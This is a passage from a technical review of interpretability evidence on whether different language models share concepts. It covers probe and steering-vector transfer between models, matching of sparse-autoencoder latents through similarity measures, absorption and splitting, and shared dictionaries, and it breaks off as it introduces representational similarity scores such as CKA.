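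Both rules come from research on *model stitching*, which originally meant joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trained adapter to see whether the combination still worked. An adapter trained on a task may learn to do part of the task itself, so a map fitted only to match activations gives clearer evidence about what the models share. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) credit the rules to Chen and colleagues, who had used affine maps to move probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders between different sizes of the same model.

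Sadeghi and Becker carried probes in all six directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. One probe separated true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and another separated positive from negative Yelp reviews. They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 Wikipedia texts, which had no labels for either concept. In all twelve combinations, the carried probe's AUROC exceeded chance by 81–91% as much as the target model's own probe did. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, the carried probe's is between 0.88 and 0.93.

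This is impressive given that the maps explained only 13–47% of the variance in activations on the true-or-false answers and the reviews. A probe needs the map to preserve just one direction, so it can still work when the map gets most of the others wrong.

However, the percentages overstate how well the probes carried over, because AUROC is compressed near 1. Sadeghi and Becker also measured the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations, and the carried probes kept only 65–79% of it. If the two classes are equally common, their scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the threshold is halfway between the averages, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 mislabels 9% of inputs, while one with 65–79% of its separation mislabels 15–19%. The two probes would therefore give different labels to at least 5–10% of inputs, even with the best threshold for each.

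### Distances to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose a few hundred texts, called *anchors*, and run them through both models. They then describe each input by the angles between its activation and those of the anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$:

$$r(x) = \big(\angle(h(x), h(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \angle(h(x), h(a_k))\big)$$

This list has $k$ entries whatever the size of the model's activations, and rotating the activation space doesn't change it. A probe trained on the lists from one model can therefore be used on the lists from another. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they don't need to decide which layers correspond.

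This raised the average AUROC for the trivia probes carried between Llama and Mistral from 0.48 to 0.94. They also tested larger groups of models, treating each in turn as the target. The carried probe in the table is the source model's probe that did best on the other source models, so the target's labels were not used to choose it.

| What the probe predicts | Target's own probe | Carried probe |
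|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Option the model will choose, TruthfulQA | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Whether a math solution will be correct | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The drop on TruthfulQA comes mainly from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.46 there, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. The math probes, which predict from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer will be right, also transferred poorly to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model outside the original group. Their AUROC there was 0.52, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself. A target may therefore contain the information even when a transferred probe fails, perhaps because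 it encodes the information in a way that the source's rule doesn't fit.

Transfer can also succeed in one direction and fail in the other. A probe for correct answers scored 0.95 when carried from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, compared with 0.96 for the larger model's own probe. In the opposite direction, the carried probe performed at chance, while the smaller model's own probe scored 0.68. Having the same extension is a symmetric relation, so successful transfer in one direction can't be enough to establish it.

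Fine-tuning degraded anchored probes less than copied ones. The refusal training lowered the anchored probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 on the smaller Qwen model and by about 0.01 or less on the larger one. This result is encouraging for comparing two versions of one model, because these unsafe requests and their safe lookalikes are closer to edge cases than most of the other test data.

Another experiment suggests that transfer between different models depends mostly on broad similarities among texts. Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors across models using only the distances between them. They matched 21% correctly, compared with 0.2% by chance. Safety probes carried over with this mostly wrong matching still had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 with the right matching and 0.55 with a random one. Presumably many of the wrong matches paired texts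 on similar subjects. If so, a carried probe could work well by detecting the kind of text, which may not be enough for edge cases.

Overall agreement between two models' anchor distances was barely related to the AUROC of probes carried between them (a rank correlation of 0.15), so it is little help in predicting from the anchors alone whether a probe will carry over.

### Aligning only what the probes can detect

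A full map has to predict thousands of coordinates, most of which matter little to a toxicity probe. Lee and Kondor align only the part of the activation space that a bank of $k$ probes uses. They stack the probes' directions as the rows of a matrix $W$. If $Wv = 0$, adding $v$ to an activation changes none of the $k$ scores. Discarding all such directions leaves a space of at most $k$ dimensions, and only these need to be aligned between the models.

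If the probe banks of two models can produce the same scores on every input, the remaining spaces are provably the same up to an invertible linear map. This result assumes the agreement we are trying to establish, so for real models the evidence has to come from experiments.

In the main experiment, the source was Qwen2.5-7B, with a bank of 11 probes for toxicity, jailbreaking, sentiment and various kinds of harm. Lee and Kondor aligned it with other models on unlabeled texts and tested the carried probes on labeled ones. The results for Mistral-7B, from a different family, varied widely:

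| Concept | Qwen's own probe | Carried to Mistral | Carried to an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Moderation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

The untrained network in the last column is a useful control. It has no concept of harm, yet the harmful-content probe reached 0.63 on it, perhaps because even random weights preserve some information about which words a text contains. The 0.77 on Mistral is therefore weaker evidence of a shared concept than its closeness to Qwen's 0.79 suggests. The toxicity and sentiment results are much stronger. For both, the carried probes did at least as well as probes trained from scratch on 500 labeled examples from the target model.

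Lee and Kondor then asked what happens to concepts that the bank does not cover. They measured coverage by the *in-span fraction*, the share of a concept's probe direction that lies in the space spanned by the bank's directions. It is 1 if the direction is a weighted sum of the bank's directions, and 0 if it is perpendicular to all of them. With a bank of eight probes, the fraction was 0.014 for privacy violations, 0.020 for sexually explicit content and 0.124 for harmful content in general.

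A map fitted on the full activations still carried all three of these concepts, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.95 on Mistral and a smaller Qwen model, compared with 0.68 to 0.78 for the restricted alignment. In a larger test with 21 concepts, five had an in-span fraction below 0.05 but still reached at least 0.75 on all three target models with the full map. Lee and Kondor call these "silent failures" because the bank gives no reason to trust the transfer. The name is a little odd, since the carried probes did work, but there was no way to know this without labels from the target.

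If a map between two models transfers almost every property that a probe can read, this is good evidence that the models hold much of the same information, but weak evidence about any one concept. For example, the successful transfer of "toxic" would not show that the models share that concept in particular.

The restricted results also show how high an AUROC can get when the probe bank barely covers a concept. Privacy violations, one such concept, reached 0.68 on Mistral, probably because texts that violate privacy tend to be harmful in other ways that the bank does detect. Jailbreaking, which had its own probe in the bank of 11, scored about the same, 0.67.

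### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Sadeghi and Becker carried steering directions between the same three models as the probes. For each concept they used the *mean difference*, which is the average activation for positive examples minus the average for negative ones. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount, so that no direction could do better just because it was applied more strongly.

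The carried directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own directions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, this share was smaller than the share of above-chance AUROC that the carried probe kept. The two percentages measure different things, and when Sadeghi and Becker used the separation between classes instead of AUROC, the probe kept the larger share in only 9 of 12. The combinations also share three models, so they are not independent, and some of the loss may come from the maps. Nine of the twelve combinations were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

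Still, there is good reason to expect a difference, because a probe may rely on information the model doesn't use. Within a single model, steering with the best probe direction for truthfulness had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness steered the model even though it was almost useless as a probe (AUROC 0.60).

"Both models have the concept" can mean that both contain the information, or that the information plays the same part in producing their answers. A probe that carries over from one model to the other supports the first, weaker claim, while a steering direction that carries over is better evidence for the second. Neither shows that the concept has the same extension in both models. For example, the same steering can make both models' answers more positive even if the models differ in which lukewarm reviews they classify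 as positive.

A steering direction carried from another model can work without resembling the target model's own direction. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean-difference direction, but produced about 70% of that direction's effect.

### Whose labels the probe has learned

Researchers trained most of these probes on labels from a fixed dataset. The label for a Yelp review is the same whichever model reads it, and researchers score both the carried probe and the target model's own probe against those labels. If both probes do well, both models represent the distinction that the labels mark, but neither model's own concept necessarily has the same boundary.

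Qwen2.5-7B flagged more than seven times as many of Yue and Vance's comments as toxic as the crowd raters did. A probe trained on Qwen's activations with the crowd's labels would be trained to pick out the crowd's much smaller set. If the probe carried over well to a second model, we would know that both models represent something close to the crowd's distinction, but we would learn nothing about the other comments that Qwen labels toxic when asked.

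Labels taken from each model's own behavior avoid this problem, but a probe trained on them can carry over even when the labeled condition holds for different questions in different models. On TruthfulQA, Bakker and Louizos's probes for the option a model was about to choose carried over almost perfectly, although the models did not all choose the same options. Llama-3.2-3B answered 56% of the questions correctly and the other five models averaged about 71%, so it must have differed from a typical one of them on at least 15% of questions. The models shared a way of encoding "I am about to answer B", and the probes detected that.

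Sadeghi and Becker found the same pattern with a more interesting concept, "unknown". They asked their three models 4,000 factual questions, took six answers to each from every model, and labeled a question "unknown" for a model if all six of its answers were wrong. Carried probes for "unknown" kept 89–96% of the target's above-chance AUROC, but the models agreed only moderately on which questions were unknown, with a kappa between 0.56 and 0.65. If two models could each answer 17% of the questions, a kappa of 0.6 would mean they differed on 11% of all questions and each failed on a third of the questions the other could answer.

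The carried probe seems to predict the target's labels better than the source's labels do. When two sets of labels have equal shares of positives, using one to predict the other gives an AUROC of $(1+\kappa)/2$, which is 0.78 to 0.83 here. The carried probes reached 0.87 to 0.93. This comparison somewhat favors the probes, because a graded score usually gets a higher AUROC than a yes-or-no label. Still, it suggests that the probes detect something like "this model is unlikely to get this right", a shared condition with a different extension in each model.

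An accurate model nearly always chooses the correct option, so a probe trained on fixed labels for that option may also partly learn to detect what the model is about to choose. This would explain why Bakker and Louizos's probes for correct answers failed on Llama-3.2-3B, which often chooses wrong answers. It would also fit their finding that such probes transferred better to more accurate target models (a rank correlation of 0.98 across 36 combinations of model and dataset).

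It should be possible to test this directly by training a probe on A's verdicts, carrying it to B, and looking only at the inputs on which A and B disagree. If the probe's labels match A's verdicts, it has carried A's boundary for the concept into B. If they match B's, it detects something that each model uses to draw its own boundary.

For the safety probes in Bakker and Louizos's table, each model wrote its own replies to the same prompts, and a third model, Llama Guard, labeled the replies safe or unsafe. The replies differed from model to model, and the share labeled unsafe ranged from 2% to 12% on the BeaverTails prompts. The source and target probes therefore did not classify the same inputs, and comparing two extensions requires a common range of inputs.

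### Comparing labels at a fixed threshold

Besides AUROC, Bakker and Louizos report recall, the share of unsafe replies that a probe catches when it flags 10% of the safe ones. The carried probes lose more on recall than on AUROC. On BeaverTails, recall fell from 82% for the target model's own probe to 64% for the carried one, and on Toxic-chat it fell from 66% to 53%.

Recall still doesn't show which replies the two probes flag. In a set of 1,000 replies with 100 unsafe, roughly the rate on Toxic-chat, the target model's own probe would flag 66 unsafe replies and 90 safe ones, and the carried probe would flag 53 unsafe and 90 safe. The probes could disagree on anywhere from 13 to 261 replies, depending on how much their flags overlap.

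Holding the false-positive rate at 10% on the target means choosing a new threshold there. A threshold taken from the source would have two problems that AUROC can't detect. The carried score includes the constant $w \cdot b + c$, and any error in it shifts every score by the same amount. Regression also compresses the scores, because the carried score leaves out whatever B's activations can't predict. If the map explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in A's score, the carried score has only that share of the variance.

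Suppose the scores are normally distributed, $R^2$ is 0.5, and the probe flags 7.6% of comments on A. Its threshold is then 1.43 standard deviations above the mean. For the carried scores, the same threshold is $1.43/\sqrt{0.5} = 2.03$ standard deviations above the mean, so the probe flags only 2.1% of comments. Compression alone would remove nearly three quarters of the flags without changing the order of the comments.

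Anchor distances have a similar problem with scale. When Bakker and Louizos used small neural networks as safety probes and kept the source model's scaling, the carried probes had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.63. Rescaling with the target model's anchors, which requires no labels, raised these to 0.77 and 0.78 but hardly changed the AUROCs of linear probes.

A stricter test would compare the labels from a probe trained on B with those from a probe carried over from A. It would fix both thresholds on ordinary data, then run both probes on a separate set of edge cases. The results should include the two-by-two table of labels and the overlap or kappa, not just each probe's accuracy. Two probes trained on different halves of B's data will also disagree on some edge cases, so only disagreement beyond that baseline counts against a shared extension. Both probes may misplace the boundary that B uses,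 so the test should also compare their labels with B's answers to the same inputs.

Sadeghi and Becker's experiment on unknown questions includes a partial version of this. They flagged a question when its score was above the 90th percentile of scores for correctly answered questions. They then compared uncertain errors, where the model repeated its wrong answer in at most two of five further attempts, with confident errors, where it did so in at least four. The uncertain errors are closer to edge cases, since a few more attempts would have produced a correct answer to some of them.

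The probe carried from Gemma to Qwen did best by AUROC, keeping 96% of the above-chance performance of Qwen's own probe. Qwen's own probe flagged uncertain errors 32 percentage points more often than confident ones, but for the carried probe this gap was only 18 points. The two probes' flag rates must therefore differ by at least 7 points on either uncertain or confident errors, since the gap shrank by 14 points. This estimate is rough because there were only 123 uncertain and 83 confident errors, and the question-by-question disagreement could be much larger than this minimum.

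## Evidence from matched sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of latents from a model's activations without the labels that a probe needs. If SAEs for two models each contain a latent that is active on insults, this suggests that both models have the concept of an insult. However, researchers often match latents by their directions, and two latents with the same direction can be active on entirely different inputs.

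### How to match latents

An SAE rebuilds the activation $a(x)$ of an input $x$ as

$$a(x) \approx b + \sum_j h_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is how strongly latent $j$ is active on input $x$, $d_j$ is its decoder direction scaled to length 1, and $b$ is a constant. A latent's extension is the set of inputs for which $h_j(x) > 0$, unless someone sets a higher threshold.

The simplest way to match two SAEs is to pair each latent in one with the most similar latent in the other, its *nearest neighbor*. Several latents may then have the same partner. *One-to-one assignment* rules this out by choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, score two SAEs by the average cosine under the best such pairing $\pi$, ignoring signs:

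$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\cos\big(d_j,\, d'_{\pi(j)}\big)\right|$$

One-to-one assignment gives every latent a partner, even one with no real counterpart, and it can't divide a latent among several others. *Optimal transport* can. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give each latent a mass proportional to its *energy*, the average of $h_j(x)^2$ over inputs. They then look for the cheapest way to move all the mass from one SAE's latents to the other's. Let $a_j$ and $b_k$ be the masses in the two SAEs, $s_{jk}$ the similarity of two latents, and $P_{jk}$ the mass that moves from $j$ to $k$. The plan minimizes

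$$\sum_{j,k} 2(1 - s_{jk})\,P_{jk} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j,\quad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k$$

plus a small penalty that makes the best plan unique.

Two SAEs trained on a tiny language model each had a latent that was most active on words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 99% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's mass. A nearest-neighbor match would have missed this asymmetry. How the mass is divided also depends on the texts. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared stories about families with stories about animals, the share of a latent's mass that went to a given counterpart changed significantly in 91 of 120 tests.

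### Direction, activity and effect

All these methods need a measure of similarity, and there are three common ones. *Decoder similarity* compares directions:

$$s_{\text{dec}} = d_j \cdot d_k$$

*Activation similarity* compares how strongly the latents are active on the same inputs. If $v_j$ and $v_k$ are their energies, it is

$$s_{\text{act}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{v_j\,v_k}}$$

*Causal similarity* compares what happens to the model's output when one removes each latent. If $F$ is the part of the model that turns the activation into an output, removing latent $j$ changes the output by $e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - h_j(x)d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big)$, and

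$$s_{\text{caus}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}}$$

Decoder similarity is a cosine, so it only makes sense within one activation space and can't directly compare latents from two models. To compare models, researchers therefore run both on the same texts and compare the latents' activations, or train one dictionary for all the models. Causal similarity can also work across models if they have the same output vocabulary.

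Activation similarity is the closest of the three to a measure of extension. A similarity of exactly 1 means the two latents' strengths are proportional on every input in the range, so their extensions are equal, while a similarity of 0 means they are never active together.

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that decoder similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, or 0 while activation similarity is 1, even if the SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. For the first case, suppose all activations lie along one direction, at varying strengths. One latent writes this direction when the strength is at most 2, and another writes it when the strength is above 2. If the direction represented how insulting a comment is, one latent would cover the mild insults and the other the severe ones. For the second case, suppose two perpendicular directions always occur together at equal strength,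 and each latent writes one of them. The latents have the same extension but a decoder similarity of 0.

A milder version of the reverse case can arise whenever one concept includes another. Suppose that every slur is toxic, and let $z_t$ and $z_s$ be the strengths of "toxic" and "slur", with directions $a_t$ and $a_s$. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the identity

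$$z_t a_t + z_s a_s = (z_t + \lambda z_s)\,a_t + z_s\,(a_s - \lambda a_t)$$

for any $\lambda \ge 0$. Both sides rebuild the same activation, and both versions of each latent are active on exactly the same inputs. But if $\lambda = 1$ and the original directions are perpendicular, the two versions of the slur latent have a decoder similarity of only 0.71.

Causal similarity combines the other two measures in a simple way if the rest of the model is linear. Let $J$ be its matrix. Removing latent $j$ then changes the output by $-h_j(x)\,Jd_j$, so

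$$s_{\text{caus}} = s_{\text{act}} \times \cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k)$$

Causal similarity therefore cannot exceed activation similarity, so two latents with very similar effects must be active on much the same inputs. But similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. The directions $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but if the later layers use only the second coordinate, the two latents change the output in opposite directions.

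Real models are not linear, but Suvorikova and colleagues showed that a similar limit still holds to first order, with each input weighted by how strongly the output responds to the two latents on that input. Directions are also a poor guide to effects in practice. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) used ablation to confirm 38,125 strong links between latents in neighboring layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model. In 88% of these links, both earlier latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the later one.

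### How a close match can lose a whole subclass

Suppose one SAE has a latent for toxic comments and another for slurs, and both are active on a toxic comment that contains a slur. A second SAE, trained on the same model, could represent such comments with a single latent that combines the two directions, and leave its general toxicity latent inactive. SAE training favors the second representation, which rebuilds the same activations with one active latent instead of two. Researchers call this *absorption* because the specific latent absorbs part of the general one.

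The two general latents have the same direction, so their decoder similarity is 1. Let $\varphi$ be the share of the first general latent's energy that comes from comments with slurs. The second is equally active on all other toxic comments and inactive on slurs, so both its own energy and the average product of the two activities are $1-\varphi$ times the first latent's energy. Therefore

$$s_{\text{act}} = \frac{1-\varphi}{\sqrt{1-\varphi}} = \sqrt{1-\varphi}$$

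With $\varphi = 0.05$, activation similarity is 0.975, which is an excellent match by any usual standard, even though the second latent misses every comment with a slur.

The loss can be much more than 5% of the comments, because energy is the square of activity. Suppose that the latent's activity on slurs is $q$ times its activity on other toxic comments. The share of toxic comments that the second latent loses is then

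$$\frac{\varphi}{\varphi + (1-\varphi)\,q^2}$$

| Activity on the lost subclass, relative to the rest | Share of active inputs lost at a similarity of 0.975 |
|---|---|
| Equal | 5% |
| Half | 17% |
| A quarter | 46% |

A latent is probably only weakly active on many of its edge cases, such as sarcastic or quoted insults. Activation similarity gives these cases very little weight, so it can be close to 1 even if two matched latents disagree on most of them.

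Optimal transport does detect the loss in this example. If the plan includes only the two latents from each SAE, and the extra penalty is negligible, it sends exactly 5% of the general latent's mass to the combined latent. The share may be different in a full dictionary, where the plan includes thousands of other latents.

*Splitting* causes a similar problem. In the simplest case, one SAE has a latent for toxic comments while another has several latents with the same direction, each active on a different kind of toxic comment. By the same calculation, a child latent that covers a share $m$ of the parent's energy has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{m}$ with the parent. If two children each cover half, each has a similarity of 0.71 with the parent and would pass a threshold of 0.7, despite missing half of the parent's energy. Decoder similarity is 1 for both children. One-to-one assignment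 would pair the parent with one child and the other child with something else.

The children together have the same extension as the parent, so the appropriate comparison is between the parent and the whole group. The same applies to absorption if an input counts as toxic whenever either the general latent or the combined one is active. But this requires first choosing which latents belong to the group, and for a concept like "toxic" that may mean deciding some edge cases in advance.

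Peng and colleagues found a real example in SAEs for one of Google's text-embedding models. In an SAE with 512 latents, a latent for inputs starting with "a" was active on 96% of those starting with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent was active on 24% of them. A new latent in the larger SAE covered 87% of the "ab" inputs, and its direction combined "ab" with some of the general "a" direction, much as in the absorption example. The directions of the two general "a" latents still consisted mainly of the same component, with weights of 0.91 and 0.92.

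At still larger sizes, a general "a" latent returned. The dip also disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents per input as the largest SAEs. So whether the latent's extension included "ab" inputs depended on the SAE's settings, even though the embedding model stayed the same.

### Retraining the SAE on one model

If two SAEs trained on the same model learn different latents, then finding different latents in two models doesn't show that the models have different concepts. The mismatch between models has to be larger than the mismatch between SAEs trained on the same model. Several studies measure this same-model mismatch by changing only the SAE's random seed, size or training data.

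Song and colleagues got fairly consistent results on Pythia-160M with TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input. When latents were matched one-to-one between training runs with different seeds, their average cosine similarity was about 0.80. The most frequently active latents averaged 0.96, but those active less than about 2.4 times per million tokens averaged 0.51. Latents for rare concepts, such as a particular slur, may therefore be among the hardest to match.

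Two SAEs can have a low matching score even when both recover the underlying features well. In one simulation, Song and colleagues built data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The SAEs recovered the known features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because having more latents than features let different runs represent the same feature in different, equally good ways.

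The evidence from changing the SAE's size is moderately encouraging. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. When they matched latents by the correlation of their activity instead, the figures were 60% and 66% for the two models. The features that persisted tended to be the common ones, which fits the paper's theory that if a model builds its activations from a fixed stock of features, larger SAEs should recover more of them, starting with the most frequent. SAEs trained on different texts had 26–59% of their directions in common, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a simpler method.

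The amount of data makes a bigger difference. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on part of the data with one trained on all 500 million tokens. It counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner, with both cosines above 0.7. For one type of SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents were shared after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on all the data. Even after 5 million tokens, two thirds of latents had the same partner by both methods, but they were often quite different from that partner. In one pair of moderate similarity, from another type of SAE, a latent for medical terms matched one for mathematical expressions and code.

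Suvorikova and colleagues found that much of the mismatch between seeds comes from latents with little energy. They used optimal transport on SAEs for three small language models, at two sizes each. The latents that made up the top 50% of the energy accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost, while those that made up the bottom 10% accounted for 28–40%. Per unit of energy, the mismatch was more than four times as large for the low-energy latents. These latents may be rare, weakly active or both, so we can't say how much of the mismatch concerns edge cases. But a good average match among high-energy latents is weak evidence that low-energy latents match too.

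### Whether matched latents respond to the same thing

Song and colleagues argue that latents with similar directions also have similar meanings. They had a language model explain each latent, then had a language model rate how similar the two explanations in each matched pair were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for the pairs with the lowest cosines, 4.1 for cosines between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for cosines above 0.58.

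This is good evidence that a very low cosine indicates a poor match. It is much weaker evidence about close matches, because the top group runs from 0.58 to almost 1 and contains 83% of the pairs. The ratings don't show whether a pair at 0.95 is any closer in meaning than a pair at 0.65.

Explanations are also too coarse to show whether two latents have the same extension. An explanation is typically a short phrase based on examples that activate the latent, often those that activate it most strongly. In the absorption example, both general latents could easily receive the explanation "toxic comments", and the rating would be 10 even though one of them is inactive on slurs. It would be more useful to test whether one latent's explanation predicts when the other is active, especially on texts that activate either latent only weakly.

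*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests whether latents with the right direction are active when they should be. Bal used a toy network with known features, 22 of which it represented well, and found the SAE latent closest in direction to each. In a deliberately poor SAE, one latent had a cosine of 0.92 with its feature, above the usual standard of 0.90, but was inactive on all 500 inputs that contained only that feature. Bal attributes this to competition between latents, because the SAE keeps only the 13 strongest and others were always stronger than this one.

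The paper's headline figure, that up to 77% of recovered features have an inactive match, is misleading. It comes from 17 of the 22 matches in the poor SAE, and only one of those 17, at 0.92, met the 0.90 standard.

In a rerun, inactive matches had cosines as high as 0.9998, even in a good SAE. In the good SAE, these matches occurred where the network stored two features in opposite directions and the SAE had a single latent for both. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, as Song and colleagues' does, so the latent counted as a match for both features, although it could be active for only one. The signed cosine for the other feature would have been close to −1, which would have ruled out the match. The case at 0.92 is therefore more worrying for careful users of these methods than the near-perfect ones. In a small test on GPT-2, Bal found a close match for 7 of 83 concepts, but one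 of the seven matched latents was never active for its concept.

### Removing a latent and its match

Another way to test a match is to remove each latent in turn and compare what happens to the model's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, which varied the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. For each pair of matched latents, Li removed one, recorded the change $\delta$ in the output, did the same with its match to get $\delta'$, and computed the error

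$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

over a set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25.

In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. Almost no pairs passed in the control experiments. The most informative control kept every decoder direction in an SAE but shuffled the encoders, so each latent had the right direction but the wrong activity. All 640 pairs had a decoder cosine of 1, and none passed. This confirms in real models what Suvorikova and colleagues' examples show in theory.

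Comparing encoders as well as decoders wasn't always enough. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 512 pairs had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, but 208 of them failed. Splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. Li tried replacing each latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE, which should work if several latents had divided the original's inputs between them. This raised the number of passes only slightly, for example from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560 in the setting with the highest rate.

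Much of the result is predictable from the layer where the SAE operates. If $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation similarity, and $r$ the ratio of the match's overall activity to the original's, the error in what the two latents add to that layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Requiring this to be at most 0.25 predicted the outcome of the output test for about 99% of pairs.

We can use this formula to see what a pass implies about extension. In the absorption example, $c = 1$ and both $r$ and $\rho$ are $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$, so the error is

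$$1 + (1-\varphi) - 2(1-\varphi) = \varphi$$

If a matched latent misses a subclass with 5% of the energy, the error is 0.05, far below the limit. A match could miss up to 25% of the energy and still pass this version of the test, while a child latent that covers only half of its parent's energy would fail. Li's test is therefore much better than decoder similarity at detecting latents that respond to different things, but it can still pass two latents that differ on an entire class of edge cases.

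### One dictionary for several models

So far, all the comparisons have been within a single model. To compare different models, researchers can train one dictionary on all of them, so that latent 500 for one model corresponds to latent 500 for another without a separate matching step. But some dictionary designs build in more agreement between the models than others do.

A *crosscoder* usually combines the activations of two models into one set of latent activities, then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate decoder. It can reveal that a latent contributes to only one model, because the latent's decoder direction for the other will be close to zero. However, each latent has a single activity for each input, and so a single extension. If two models both represent toxicity but disagree about sarcastic comments, the toxicity latent can't be active for one and inactive for the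 other. The crosscoder would have to express the difference through additional latents or leave it as reconstruction error.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, use a design that lets models disagree about which latents are active on a text. They trained small networks, called adapters, to translate the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B into a shared space. They then trained a single SAE with 32,768 latents on the translated activations. For each text, one can encode each model's activation separately and compare which latents are active. They later added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its adapters.

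On any input, the SAE keeps the 32 strongest latents. For the same text in two different models, the overlap between these two sets was 0.59–0.61 on average, measured as intersection over union, compared with about 0.001 for random sets. An overlap of 0.6 means that about 24 of the 32 latents are the same, since

$$\frac{24}{32 + 32 - 24} = 0.6$$

The models share most of their active latents, but when a latent is active for one model, it is inactive for the other on the same text about a quarter of the time. Pairs that included OLMo did as well as the others, although the SAE was not trained on OLMo's activations.

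These figures probably overstate how similar language models are in general. Kim and colleagues selected models whose activations they could align with Llama's, and the candidates they rejected aligned very poorly. Some of the agreement also comes from the method, because they trained the adapters to place the same text at nearby points for every model, and trained OLMo's adapter to reproduce the average of the other four.

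The method can also make models appear to disagree when they may not. The 32nd and 33rd strongest latents may be almost equally strong, so a tiny difference in the activations can swap them. The translation isn't exact either. When Kim and colleagues translated one model's activation and inserted it into another, the second model's next-token prediction matched the one it made with its own activation 72–88% of the time. We don't know how much of the mismatch comes from translation errors and how much from real differences between the models' concepts.

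An average over all latents also doesn't show how much overlap there is for any one concept. Kim and colleagues report overlaps of 0.85 for a latent that responds to cardinal numbers and 0.82 for one that responds to nationalities, both well above the average. These concepts have fairly clear boundaries. Agreement is probably lower for "toxic" or "sarcastic", but the paper gives no comparable figures for them.

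A shared dictionary could be used to test whether two models apply the concept of toxicity to the same comments. One could choose a group of latents for toxicity using ordinary comments, fix an activity threshold for each model, and run both models on reclaimed slurs, sarcastic praise and quoted insults. For each type of comment, a two-by-two table would show how often the latents were active in both models, only the first, only the second, or neither. Repeating the procedure with newly trained adapters and a new SAE would show how many of the disagreements are due to the method. Disagreements that remained in every repetition and occurred mainly in one type of comment would be good evidence that the two models represent toxicity differently for that type.

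## Evidence from representational similarity scores

A representational similarity score compares two whole layers at once, whereas matching SAE latents compares two models one component at a time. To compute the score, researchers run the same $n$ inputs through both models and collect the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. This requires no labels, probes or dictionaries, so the scores are easy to compute for almost any pair of models.

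### Three common scores

Linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) begins by subtracting the mean from each column of $X$ and $Y$. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

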